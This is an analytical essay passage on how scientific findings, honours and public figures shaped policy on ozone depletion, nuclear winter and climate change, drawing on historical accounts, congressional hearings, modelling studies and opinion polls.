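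The ozone hole is a standard example of a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible event that brings a problem to policymakers' notice. Until then, people had pictured the ozone layer thinning slowly. The phrase "ozone hole", which Grundmann credits to Rowland, suggested something far more urgent.

In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, under which industrial countries would halve their use of CFCs by 1998. That February, Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, had thought only a 10 to 20% cut was feasible over the next decade.

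How much the Antarctic ozone hole contributed to the Montreal Protocol is disputed. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told a Senate committee that the treaty rested on unproven theory. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005), he recalled that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the talks because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. At existing emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years, and the few ground-level measurements of ultraviolet light showed a decrease.

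IISD, by contrast, credits the discovery of the ozone hole with spurring governments to move from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol in only two years. Grundmann, a sociologist, also argues that the discovery focused policymakers' attention, especially because nobody had expected the hole.

The two sides disagree less about the science than about its influence. Grundmann accepts that no agreed explanation of the hole existed when governments signed the treaty. A collapse that the theory had failed to predict was weak evidence for the theory, so Benedick's delegation had good reason not to build its case on the hole. But the hole showed that ozone could vanish quickly on a huge scale, which was a strong reason to put the subject at the top of an agenda. It could therefore have raised attention a great deal and belief in the CFC theory only a little. Benedick took part in the negotiations,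 so he is a good witness to the arguments delegates used, but a weaker one to why their governments wanted a treaty. The story of statesmen acting on foresight also flatters the negotiators.

Press coverage fits this reading only loosely. Grundmann counted eight articles on the subject in *The New York Times* in the weeks before the signing, and only two in the whole German press. At the time, the United States was pushing for strong controls and the European Community was resisting them. But Lang recalled that the American delegation sought media coverage to put pressure on the Europeans, so the coverage was partly a result of the policy.

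### Assessments and business interests

In the early 1980s six official bodies were producing separate reports on ozone. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist, told Grundmann that industry "and other people" were looking at the differences between the reports instead of what they had in common. Watson therefore organised a single international assessment, published in 1986. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year, and it ran to nearly 1,100 pages.

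The policy scholar Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that assessments of this kind were crucial to the treaty because they gave scientific claims an influence over governments and companies that the same claims lacked on their own, however well known and well tested. By this account, policymakers needed a joint statement that the other parties could not easily dismiss, because a true finding or a distinguished scientist was not enough.

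Kevin Fay, a former opponent of regulation who represented the companies that made and used CFCs, told Congress in 1995 that in 1980 they had expected rigorous analysis to disprove the theory. After their own experts took part in the 1986 assessment, they concluded that continued growth in CFCs might create serious and unacceptable risks. According to Watson, the Soviet Union also became less sceptical once its scientists joined in. Participation may have persuaded both groups more than any prize could, because they could see how the scientists had reached their conclusions.

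But Fay was looking back nine years, and his members also had a commercial reason to change their minds. The spray-can ban had hurt American producers while their European competitors went on selling propellants. According to Grundmann, American companies complained of an unfair disadvantage and wanted the rest of the world to accept similar rules. European producers kept resisting controls and citing scientific uncertainty, although the European Commission had helped sponsor the same assessment. As with the British and American rules on recombinant DNA, both sides had the same science, so it cannot explain why they behaved differently.

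In September 1986 Joseph Glas, who ran the CFC business at DuPont, the market leader, wrote that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years and that he saw no immediate hazard. He still supported a treaty to limit worldwide emissions because CFC production had begun to grow again, all the models predicted significant ozone losses if it reached three to five times its level at the time, and nobody could say what rate of growth was safe. He did not mention the Antarctic hole. He also wrote that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years if the market or regulation gave companies an incentive to develop them.

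Glas's letter shows that the company changed its position on policy while its stated estimate of the present danger stayed much the same. It also suggests why five companies in four countries, which then made most of the world's CFCs, could make an agreement achievable. Falkner (2005) treats business support for regulation as key to effective environmental treaties. Substitutes alone cannot explain the timing, however, since DuPont published its findings on possible replacements in 1980 and then did not act on them.

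### DuPont changes its mind

In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, quotes his reply that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". He also repeated the company's 1975 promise to stop production if CFCs proved a threat to health.

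Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group that had reviewed all the measurements, reported that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere, including North America, Europe, China and Japan, had fallen by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986. According to NJIT, DuPont announced three weeks after Heckert's refusal that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available.

The scientists' reputations did not change during those three weeks, so DuPont's reversal is unusually good evidence that measurements changed a decision. The company's 1975 promise made the measurements awkward to ignore, and the prospect of substitutes made the promise affordable. Benedick says that the panel implicated CFCs beyond dispute, while Grundmann says that it established a global decline in ozone without a consensus on the cause. The evidence against CFCs was stronger over Antarctica, where an expedition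 in September 1987 had found high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal ozone loss yet recorded.

The expedition announced its first results about two weeks after the Montreal signing. In his book chapter *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons*, Parson writes that the claims about Antarctica and worldwide loss were first resolved in the year after the Protocol, and he links this to the growing calls for complete elimination. Governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half while the risk was still largely speculative, and they agreed to abolish them after scientists had observed the loss. In 1992 they moved the deadline from 2000 to the end of 1995.

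### A Nobel Prize in the middle of an argument

The Republicans won control of the House in the 1994 elections, and some of them set out to reverse the ban. On 11 January 1995, according to the Congressional Record, the majority whip, Tom DeLay of Texas, introduced a bill to repeal the whole section of the Clean Air Act that protected the ozone layer. John Doolittle of California proposed postponing the ban until 2000 because, Down To Earth reported, he thought there was too little scientific evidence for the earlier date.

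Dana Rohrabacher, another California Republican, held a hearing on the bills on 20 September. The American Institute of Physics' *Representatives Question Science Behind CFC Phaseout* (1995) reports that he promised to hear both sides equally. Fred Singer, an environmental scientist who had long disputed the CFC theory, testified that no scientific consensus existed. Watson replied that hundreds of scientists, some of them former sceptics, had prepared and reviewed the assessments. A legislator who judged by credentials would have found professors and government scientists on both sides. In a lecture two years earlier, Rowland had worried that the public had no way to choose between apparent experts.

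DeLay called ozone depletion a "media scare". Lynn Rivers, a Democrat from Michigan, then held up the latest international assessment, which 200 scientists had written and another 200 had reviewed, and asked why he had not read it. DeLay had little answer, according to *The Exterminator* in the Houston Press. When Rivers challenged Doolittle about the published research, Doolittle said he would not get involved in "peer-review mumbo-jumbo", as the Government Accountability Project (2012) recounts from the transcript.

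Three weeks after the hearing, on 11 October, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (1995) gave the chemistry prize to Rowland, Molina and Paul Crutzen. Crutzen had shown around 1970 that nitrogen oxides also destroy ozone, and later helped start the debate about smoke from nuclear war.

The award did not soften DeLay. Mother Jones quoted him as calling it "the Nobel appeasement prize", and Houston Press reported that he called the people who chose the winners Swedish environmental extremists. Singer made the same complaint in more polished form in *Swedish Academy's Choice Of Honorees Signals That Ozone Politics Played A Role* (1996), accusing the Academy of making a political statement. Another House member entered into the Congressional Record a commentary, dated six days after the announcement, that described the laureates as disciples of a scare. All three reactions protected an existing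 view by attacking the judges. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, which means judging evidence by whether it suits what one already wants to believe.

Neither Rohrabacher nor Doolittle seems to have said anything memorable about the prize. Within weeks of it, Rohrabacher held his next hearing, on climate models. The American Institute of Physics reported that he asked whether scientists were certain enough to justify changing the lives of millions of Americans. Because the hearing was about climate, it does not show what he now thought about ozone, but he had plainly not become more deferential to scientific authority.

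The prize should not have changed a well-informed legislator's mind by much. The Swedish Academy had drawn on the same published research as the assessment that Rivers held up, so its verdict added little independent evidence about CFCs. The prize could have helped a legislator who had read none of that research but trusted the Academy. DeLay had not read the assessment and did not trust the Academy.

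Both bills "went nowhere", according to a former committee staff member who attended the hearing and wrote about the legislation for the Government Accountability Project. The ban went ahead. The bills' prospects had been poor before the prize. Fay, speaking for an alliance of 250 companies and organisations, had told the subcommittee that the scientific basis for the ban was credible and that industry had already developed substitutes. DeLay also faced a Democratic president with a veto and a group of 30 to 40 Republicans who opposed weakening environmental law. Neither bill reached a vote on the House floor, so the episode gives no evidence of how the prize affected undecided members.

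## Nuclear winter, 1982 to the present

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 chemistry prize with Rowland and Molina, also helped raise the alarm over nuclear winter, the hypothesis that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war would block enough sunlight to cool the land and ruin harvests, even in countries far from the fighting. Its best-known advocate, the astronomer Carl Sagan, was much more famous than Crutzen or Rowland, but the National Academy of Sciences declined to elect him in 1992. The episode therefore helps to separate the influence of fame from that of scientific honours.

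### Smoke, soot and cold

A nuclear explosion over a city ignites buildings, vehicles and fuel stores for kilometres around. The fires give off soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain soon washes out soot that stays low, but a very intense fire can carry it towards the stratosphere, above the weather. Sunlight then heats the soot and the air around it, so both rise further, and winds spread the soot around the globe. It may stay up for years, while the ground receives less light and cools.

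Soot from a nuclear war would cool the climate much more than the dust that explosions throw up. Physics Today reported in 1985 that dust from a large war might cool the Northern Hemisphere by about 1 °C over a year. The first calculations that included soot gave temperature drops of up to about 35 °C.

Nobody can test the whole hypothesis without a nuclear war, so researchers split it into steps. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024) explain this approach in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Researchers estimate which targets the bombs would hit, how much would burn, how much soot the fires would make, how high the soot would rise and how it would spread. They can check some of these steps against natural events. Sagan's group first calculated the cooling from volcanic eruptions, generally a fraction of a degree, and found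 that the results agreed well with measurements. In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada made Washington, D.C., several degrees cooler than forecast.

Volcanoes and forest fires do not show how much of a modern city would burn, and errors multiply at each step of the estimate. Scientists must estimate the material burned, the soot produced per tonne and the share of soot that reaches the stratosphere. If they could be wrong by a factor of two about each, their figure for soot in the stratosphere could be eight times too high or too low.

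In 1982 Crutzen and the American chemist John Birks published the first quantitative estimate of how smoke from a nuclear war would affect sunlight. They concentrated on forest fires and did not calculate temperatures, but they expected famine and disease to afflict all but a few of the war's survivors. Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan (1983), known from their initials as TTAPS, added burning cities and calculated how much temperatures would fall. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", which they used in the title of their paper in *Science*.

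TTAPS found that in many wars of several thousand megatons, daylight could fall to a few per cent of normal and land temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war, the land was at about −20 °C a month after the explosions and stayed colder than normal for 300 days. They called the results "necessarily imprecise". Their one-dimensional climate model followed a single column of air from the ground upwards, so it could not represent winds blowing heat inland from the oceans. Critics also faulted its treatment of rain, which removes smoke.

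### Sagan's campaign

The public heard about nuclear winter almost two months before the *Science* paper appeared on 23 December 1983. On 30 October the Sunday supplement *Parade* carried Sagan's article *Nuclear Winter* (1983). The next day he told scientists and reporters in Washington that he wished his findings were "only a ghost story", as Fellman recalled in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. Sagan had not bypassed experts entirely, since Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate in physics, had sent the five authors a memo in August.

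Sagan wanted a change in policy as well as publicity. In the winter issue of *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued for cutting the world's strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size. He estimated that a climatic catastrophe became possible at between 500 and 2,000 warheads. According to the historian William Knoblauch (2014), in an *H-Diplo Article Review*, Sagan also worked with a public relations firm, prepared a campus tour and joined the television discussion that followed *The Day After*, a drama about nuclear war. The discussion reached tens of millions of people.

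Sagan's fame brought the hypothesis attention. The environmental journalist Andrew Revkin, interviewed for The World's *How the threat of nuclear winter changed the Cold War* (2016), credited its weight partly to Sagan's name. But that fame came from his television series, *Cosmos*, and a Pulitzer Prize for a popular book. His chief opponent, Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, was the more decorated scientist and had belonged to the National Academy of Sciences since 1948, so a legislator who went by scientific honours would have listened to Teller.

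The Academy refused Sagan membership in 1992, too late to affect the debate, though a careful aide could have noticed in 1983 that he was not a member. His supporters blamed resentment of his popularity. Academy ballots are secret, so nobody can say how much the nuclear winter campaign contributed. In 1994 the Academy gave him its Public Welfare Medal, which recognises the use of science for the public good.

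Sagan's advocacy made him easier to dismiss. Teller called him a "propagandizer", as Andrew Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*. Legislators had some reason to discount Sagan, because a committed opponent of the arms race might have publicised such a result even on thin evidence. They had similar reason to discount Teller, whose employer, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, stood to gain from President Reagan's military build-up. Teller did not deny that cooling could happen, but argued that nobody knew enough to say how much.

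In an internal 1983 study, Livermore scientists calculated that a full-scale war could cut the light reaching the Northern Hemisphere by 90% or more and cool continental land by up to 30 °C, according to a summary reproduced by Portside (2024). The government could therefore learn of the danger from its own weapons laboratory, without relying on Sagan.

### A committee with admirals on it

Early in 1983, months before Sagan's publicity began, the Pentagon asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the Academy, to assess the atmospheric effects of nuclear war. Officials may have heard about the TTAPS calculations, since Turco worked for a defence contractor, but their interest cannot have come from Sagan's article in *Parade*.

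The National Research Council's *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange* (1985) drew its authority from the people and institutions listed in its front matter. The committee's 18 members included two retired vice admirals and a scientist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, alongside Birks, Toon and Turco. Another member, the physicist Jonathan Katz, told readers of *The New York Times* in January 1985 that the science was not settled. Sagan was not on the committee. The Defense Nuclear Agency funded the report, and a separate group reviewed it.

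The committee released its report in December 1984. It considered severe effects over much of the Northern Hemisphere a clear possibility but gave no simple verdict. Frank Press, the council's chairman, wrote of "profound gaps in existing knowledge" and called the report an interim statement. Officials who distrusted Sagan's politics could not so easily distrust a panel that the Pentagon had commissioned and that included both believers and doubters. Like the international ozone assessment of 1986, the report gave opposing sides a common reference. It made a weaker claim than Sagan did, and it recommended research but did not propose cutting arsenals.

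### What Washington did

Congress held its first hearing on the subject in September 1982, in response to Crutzen and Birks. Sagan's campaign led to more hearings. In May 1984 Representative Timothy Wirth of Colorado brought Sagan and Teller together before members of Congress, then sought an amendment to the defence bill. Committees held hearings that July and September, and again in March and October 1985. Congress also ordered the secretary of defense to review the science and its implications for policy.

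The Pentagon delivered its review in March 1985. It did not dispute that nuclear war might change the climate, but said the possibility only strengthened the existing principle that "nuclear war must be prevented", which it believed deterrence was doing. It also rejected the idea that fear of a climatic disaster would restrain Soviet leaders enough for the United States to relax. A *Nature* headline summed up the Pentagon's answer as "so what?" Congress asked for another report in 1986.

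Reagan accepted that a nuclear winter was "theoretically possible", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2022). He used the danger to argue for the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan to shoot down missiles in flight. The historian Lawrence Badash (2009) wrote in the introduction to his book *A Nuclear Winter's Tale* that the administration "co-opted" nuclear winter. It eventually agreed that the effect was real, but claimed that building more arms and missile defences would prevent the war that would cause it.

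Sagan and Reagan could reason from the same risk to different policies because the science did not determine the remedy. If the climate could collapse after a war, cutting warheads below the danger level would help, but so would anything else that made war less likely. Scouras and colleagues found no clear evidence that either superpower changed its nuclear policy because of nuclear winter.

Some people inside the government considered the consequences of a nuclear winter. *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) described a study for the Pentagon that questioned civil defence planning and the choice of targets but did not represent official policy. A spokesman for the federal civil defence agency admitted that the agency had not examined the long-range implications.

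Others attacked the science because they disliked the policies Sagan attached to it. Hardline anticommunists set up the George C. Marshall Institute to oppose scientists who favoured arms control, and the institute later joined the climate debate.

### What Moscow believed

The Soviet government announced that scientists had adequately proved the theory of nuclear winter. The political scientist Leon Goure told Congress in 1984 that Soviet sources drew from it only the lesson that the United States should accept Soviet arms control proposals. He saw no public sign that the theory had changed Soviet strategy or civil defence.

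American intelligence analysts wrote in December 1984 that they understood Soviet research and public statements on nuclear winter fairly well but did not know what Soviet leaders privately thought. Their document, *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter*, was released through The Black Vault.

Despite its public alarm about nuclear winter, the Soviet government refused to tell its own citizens about it, according to the historian Paul Rubinson, whose findings Knoblauch recounts. Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an independent peace group called the Moscow Trust Group, publicised it, and a court tried him for "aggravated hooliganism". He was still in prison when International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a joint Soviet and American organisation, won the 1985 Nobel Peace Prize. Dissidents complained that the honour had gone to people whom the Soviet government approved of.

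Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, gave the theory much more credit. He said in a 2000 interview that American and Russian models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that Gorbachev had said the theory influenced his concern about the arms race.

Historians disagree about how much this proves. Badash concluded that nuclear winter had little influence on policy. Rubinson thinks that Congress largely ignored it but that some Soviet leaders, including Gorbachev, listened. He places it among several causes of the end of the Cold War. Gorbachev is the best witness to his own thinking, but he was speaking 13 years after he and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing a class of nuclear missiles, and concern for the planet is a more flattering explanation than a failing economy. The treaty also left tens of thousands of warheads,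 far above Sagan's threshold. Nuclear winter may well have made Gorbachev more eager to reach agreements, but their terms do not suggest that anyone designed them to prevent it.

### Nuclear autumn and the Kuwait fires

Better models soon predicted less cooling. In *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* (*Foreign Affairs*, summer 1986), Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research reported results from a three-dimensional model that included winds, ocean heat and the removal of smoke by rain. The predicted cooling was smaller and shorter, closer to autumn than to winter. They gave the global apocalypse "a vanishingly low level of probability", but still thought the cooling could gravely damage farming in countries outside the war.

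The revision hurt Sagan more than it hurt the basic hypothesis. In *Foreign Affairs* he had raised the possibility of human extinction, which now looked badly overstated. But not all later studies found milder effects, and models from the early 1990s still gave average cooling on land of 10 to 20 °C.

In January 1991, as war approached in the Persian Gulf, Sagan made a testable forecast that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might rise high enough to disrupt farming across South Asia. Fred Singer, who later testified against the CFC theory, debated him on television and predicted that the smoke would stay low and wash out within days. Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of wells. The smoke darkened the sky and cooled the Gulf region by several degrees, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the disruption in Asia did not occur. Sagan later admitted the mistake in print.

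The Kuwait oil fires tested only one step of the theory, how high smoke rises, and only for oil wells burning separately in a desert. A firestorm in a dense city draws air inwards and can form a single powerful column, so the result is weak evidence about cities. Few legislators would have known that. The Kuwait forecast was their one chance to compare Sagan's warning with what happened, and his opponent had done better. In his account of how the subject faded, Badash lists the fires, budget cuts and the administration's adoption of the theory. Scouras and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the end of the Cold War.

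### The argument since 2007

Research revived in 2007, when some of the scientists who had studied nuclear winter in the 1980s began to model a war between India and Pakistan. Scouras and colleagues compared the main studies, several of which are included here.

| Study | War modelled | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | US and Soviet Union, 5,000 megatons | Land at about −20 °C after a month |
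| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | India and Pakistan, just over one megaton | Average global cooling of 1.25 °C for years |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 | US and Russia, 150 million tonnes of soot | Global cooling of 7 to 8 °C for years |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | India and Pakistan | Cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C at its greatest |
| Los Alamos, 2018 | The same war as Mills | Modest effects for a few years and no nuclear winter |
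| Livermore, 2020 | India and Pakistan | More cooling than Los Alamos found, over a shorter time than Mills found |

Los Alamos and Mills simulated the same war with the same climate model but disagreed about how high the smoke would rise, which depends mainly on how much fuel a city contains and whether its fires merge into a firestorm. In 2019 Alan Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the fire in the Los Alamos simulation was unlike the mass fires that would follow an attack on a crowded city. Canadian wildfires in 2017 gave their side some support, because the smoke rose as high as 23 kilometres and lasted more than eight months. Forest fires differ from city fires, but these showed that sunlight can lift soot as it does in the models.

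Ross sees a division between independent scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at the weapons laboratories, who mostly doubt it. Los Alamos fits this pattern well, but Livermore fits it less well because its 2020 study found more cooling than Los Alamos had and its internal 1983 study was close to TTAPS. A policymaker could reasonably watch for institutional bias, but knowing where an author works does not replace evidence about how much fuel a city holds.

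The revival drew much less official attention than the first debate. Congress held no hearings on it, but in 2021 asked for a new assessment. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) sets out four possible wars, of 2,000, 400, 150 and one warheads, for future researchers to use. Its committee did no modelling and did not estimate each war's effect on the climate. It recommended that agencies compare the models by running them under common assumptions. Forty years after the first Academy report, the largest uncertainties still included what would burn and how high the smoke would rise.

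The United Nations has started its own study. In December 2024, according to UNA-UK, 144 countries voted for a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia, all nuclear-armed, voted against it. The Secretary-General appointed 21 experts in July 2025, and they will report in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. A deputy chair, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, told The Japan Times and other reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that such a war "would annihilate the human race". He has strong moral standing, but he stated the conclusion before the panel had done the research, and governments that opposed the study may use that against the panel.

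### Telling the public about nuclear winter

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) reports a survey experiment on how information about nuclear winter affects people's views. Ingram, of the University of Cambridge, surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. He showed half of each group two graphics for about a minute. The graphics summarised a 2022 study which estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people, and a note said that the scale remained controversial. Everyone then read invented news stories in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and rated possible responses.

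In the United States, 158 of the 750 people who had not seen the graphics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 131 of the 750 who had. In Britain the numbers were 157 and 135. Ingram reports these as falls of about 16% and 13%, which are relative to the minority who supported a strike without seeing the graphics. As a share of everyone asked, support fell by three to four percentage points, from 21.1% to 17.5% in the United States and from 20.9% to 18.0% in Britain.

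Ingram describes all his results as statistically significant at the 95% level. In a standard two-sided test on these counts, neither country reaches that level alone (p is about 0.08 for the United States and 0.15 for Britain), but the two together do (p is about 0.02). The graphics probably reduced support a little, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The American drop came entirely from Democrats, among whom the number of supporters fell from 96 to 66. Among other American respondents it rose slightly, from 62 to 65.

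The design leaves it unclear what changed people's answers. The graphics also gave the death toll from the explosions, and only the group that saw them had first answered questions about how people would die in a nuclear war. Ingram measured support for a strike, so the results do not show whether anyone came to think a nuclear winter more likely. He also attached no eminent scientist's name to the information, so fame and honours played no part in the effect, whatever its size.

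He also asked those who saw the graphics what they already knew about nuclear winter. In the United States, 9.1% claimed a good understanding from the debates of the 1980s, and 5.2% from recent academic studies. In Britain, the figures were 5.4% and 1.6%.

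## Climate change, 1988 to the present

On 23 June 1988, with much of the United States in drought, Senator Timothy Wirth held a hearing on global warming. He had brought Sagan and Teller together to debate nuclear winter four years earlier. James Hansen, who directed a NASA climate laboratory, told the senators he was 99% confident that the recent warming was a real trend, not natural variation, and *The New York Times* put his testimony on its front page. Syukuro Manabe, whose computer models had shaped the field, also testified and later recalled that the senators were much less impressed by him than by Hansen. Neither man then belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Manabe won a Nobel Prize for his climate models in 2021.

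### From projection to observation

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off. In 1967 Manabe and a colleague calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the surface by about 2.3 °C and cool the stratosphere. A brighter sun would warm both, so scientists could tell the two causes apart by measuring temperatures at different heights. From the 1970s the German physicist Klaus Hasselmann developed statistical methods for finding such patterns, known as "fingerprints", in noisy weather records.

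In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that natural variation might explain the warming so far. In 1995 it found a "discernible human influence", in 2007 it called human causation "very likely", and in 2021 it called human influence "unequivocal". Scientists could now observe part of a danger that had once been almost entirely a projection, though some of the worst possibilities, such as the rapid collapse of an ice sheet, are still speculative.

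The ozone dispute was largely over before its scientists won their Nobel Prize, whereas evidence, honours and political decisions on climate change have accumulated together for more than thirty years.

| Year | Evidence | US decisions | Honours and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Hansen reports a warming trend | Senate hearing | |
| 1992 | | Senate approves the UN climate convention (October) | World Scientists' Warning (November) |
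| 1997 | IPCC has found a human influence (1995) | Senate votes 95–0 against a treaty that exempts developing countries | |
| 2007 | IPCC calls warming "unequivocal" | Senators introduce an emissions bill, which fails in 2008 | Peace Prize to Al Gore and the IPCC (October) |
| 2015 | | US pledges cuts (March) and joins in the Paris Agreement (December) | Mainau Declaration (July) |
| 2021 | IPCC calls human influence "unequivocal" | US rejoins the Paris Agreement (February) | Physics prize to Manabe and Hasselmann (October) |
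| 2022 | | Congress funds clean energy without a single Republican vote | |
| 2025–26 | | Congress cuts back that funding; US leaves the Paris Agreement again | |

In 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, organised the World Scientists' Warning to Humanity. Its chairman, Henry Kendall, had shared the 1990 Nobel Prize in physics. About 1,700 scientists signed, including most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences, but the warning came too late to affect the Senate's vote on the climate convention, which had been approved the month before. The warning also covered water, soil, forests, fisheries and population, so a senator could not easily tell how many signatories had thought hard about climate. That summer dozens of laureates, some of whom also signed the warning, had signed the Heidelberg Appeal, which warned against an "irrational ideology" opposed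 to scientific and industrial progress.

In July 2015, 36 Nobel laureates at a meeting in Germany signed the Mainau Declaration, which asked governments to act decisively at that December's climate conference in Paris. The number of signatories later reached 76. The United States had already announced its pledge jointly with China in November 2014 and submitted it in March 2015. The laureates wrote "not as experts in the field of climate change" but as scientists who respected the process behind the IPCC's reports.

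The 1997 Senate vote shows especially clearly that policymakers can believe in a risk and still oppose a treaty to reduce it. Every Democrat who voted, including some of the Senate's strongest environmentalists, opposed a treaty that would bind the United States but not China or India. Many of them accepted the science but objected to the terms.

Honours don't seem to have determined when Congress paid attention to climate change either. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of floor speeches from 1996 to 2015, found that the legislative agenda on climate change adapted to news stories and external events. Prizes also make the news, but they compete for attention with hurricanes, treaties and elections.

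### Two parties, two opinions

The American polling firm Gallup asked about global warming in 1997 and has asked every March since 2001. *The Political Divide on Climate Change* (Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh, 2016) breaks the answers down by party. In 1997, 48% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats believed that the effects of warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were 42% and 76%.

The divide has since become much wider. According to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026), 28% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats now believe that the effects of climate change have begun. The share who blame human activity for rising temperatures has fallen from 52% to 28% among Republicans since 2001 and risen from 72% to 90% among Democrats. Only 6% of Republicans worry a great deal about the problem, the lowest figure Gallup has recorded.

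Poll results on the causes of climate change depend partly on the question asked. In March 2026, Gallup found that 64% of Americans blamed human activity. Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change* (2026) reported 48% for the same month. Gallup asked people to choose between human and natural causes, while Pew also counted those who saw no solid evidence of warming or were not sure, who made up 29% of its sample. Both polls found a divide between the parties. Pew measured the gap at 54 points, and it has been at least 46 points in every Pew survey since 2016.

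The polls also do not follow the same people from year to year. If a Republican who accepts the science starts calling herself an independent, the share of Republicans who accept it falls even though nobody has changed their mind about the climate. Yearly polls can show that opinion moved after an event, but not that the event caused the change, because many other things happened in the same year.

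Dunlap and colleagues found that between 2001 and 2008, 79% of college-educated Democrats said that warming had begun, against 58% of other Democrats. Among Republicans, the figures were 49% and 43%, and from 2009 to 2016 the difference was only one point. College-educated Republicans had presumably heard of the scientists' warnings as often as college-educated Democrats had, which counts against a simple lack of information as the explanation for their doubts.

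### Following the leaders

Most researchers explain the partisan split by *party cues*, signals of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters use to form their own views. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that supporters divided along party lines only as they learned about the issue and their leaders' views on it.

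*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012) combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern from 2002 to 2010. It then tested whether concern changed with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning, or the words and votes of politicians. Politicians and the state of the economy had the largest effects. Extreme weather had no effect, and the spread of scientific information had a minimal one. Media coverage also affected concern, but it mostly reflected politicians' actions and the economy.

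Two of the three researchers extended the analysis to 2013 and again found that politicians influenced public concern, but scientific information now had no effect. They cautioned that about fifty quarterly observations were too few to establish causation. Another extension, to 2014, analysed the parties separately and found a difference that the average across the whole public had concealed. Scientific reports raised concern among Democrats but had no effect on Republicans' concern, which fell when liberal media covered the subject.

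Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, looked for places and times in which the cues differed. He found that American conservatives who followed the news were more sceptical about warming than those who did not. Following the news made no difference to their doubts about evolution, so conservatives do not simply distrust science more as they learn more. In the 1990s, before the media portrayed climate as a party issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it. The United States was also the only country he studied where interest in politics significantly predicted both conservatives' doubt and liberals' belief.

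It is less clear whose signals matter. In a survey experiment, Tesler found evidence that Americans would doubt human-caused warming less if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, instead stress the opposing party. They measured scepticism in nearly 200 polls and used software to count politicians' messages in news coverage. Scepticism, including among Republicans, moved with party leaders' messages, especially those of Democrats. Merkley and Stecula call this a *backlash*, a loss of support among part of the audience caused by the message or by who delivers it. They also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans recruited online to support the claim that the messages helped cause the scepticism.

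These explanations are compatible, since a Republican voter may notice both that Democrats are alarmed and that her own leaders aren't. Meyer (2018), in *Political Parties and Climate Change Skepticism*, gives the best evidence that leaders cause some of the change. He compared states where a Republican narrowly won the governorship with states where one narrowly lost. These states had much the same voters, so later differences in their beliefs probably came from the result. He found that electing a Republican lowered constituents' belief in global warming, but he tested the effect of the governor's party, not of anything a particular politician said.

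### Gore and the 2007 Peace Prize

Al Gore had been Bill Clinton's vice-president and the Democrats' presidential candidate in 2000. His documentary about climate change, *An Inconvenient Truth*, reached cinemas in May 2006 and won an Academy Award in February 2007. On 12 October that year, he and the IPCC jointly won the Nobel Peace Prize. The prize honoured a party politician together with the main scientific authority on the subject, though it is not strictly a scientific honour, because a committee appointed by Norway's parliament awards it.

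Six days later two senators, the independent Joseph Lieberman and the Republican John Warner, introduced a bill to cap emissions. They had published an outline in August, so the prize did not prompt the bill. In June 2008 its supporters failed to get the 60 votes they needed to end debate.

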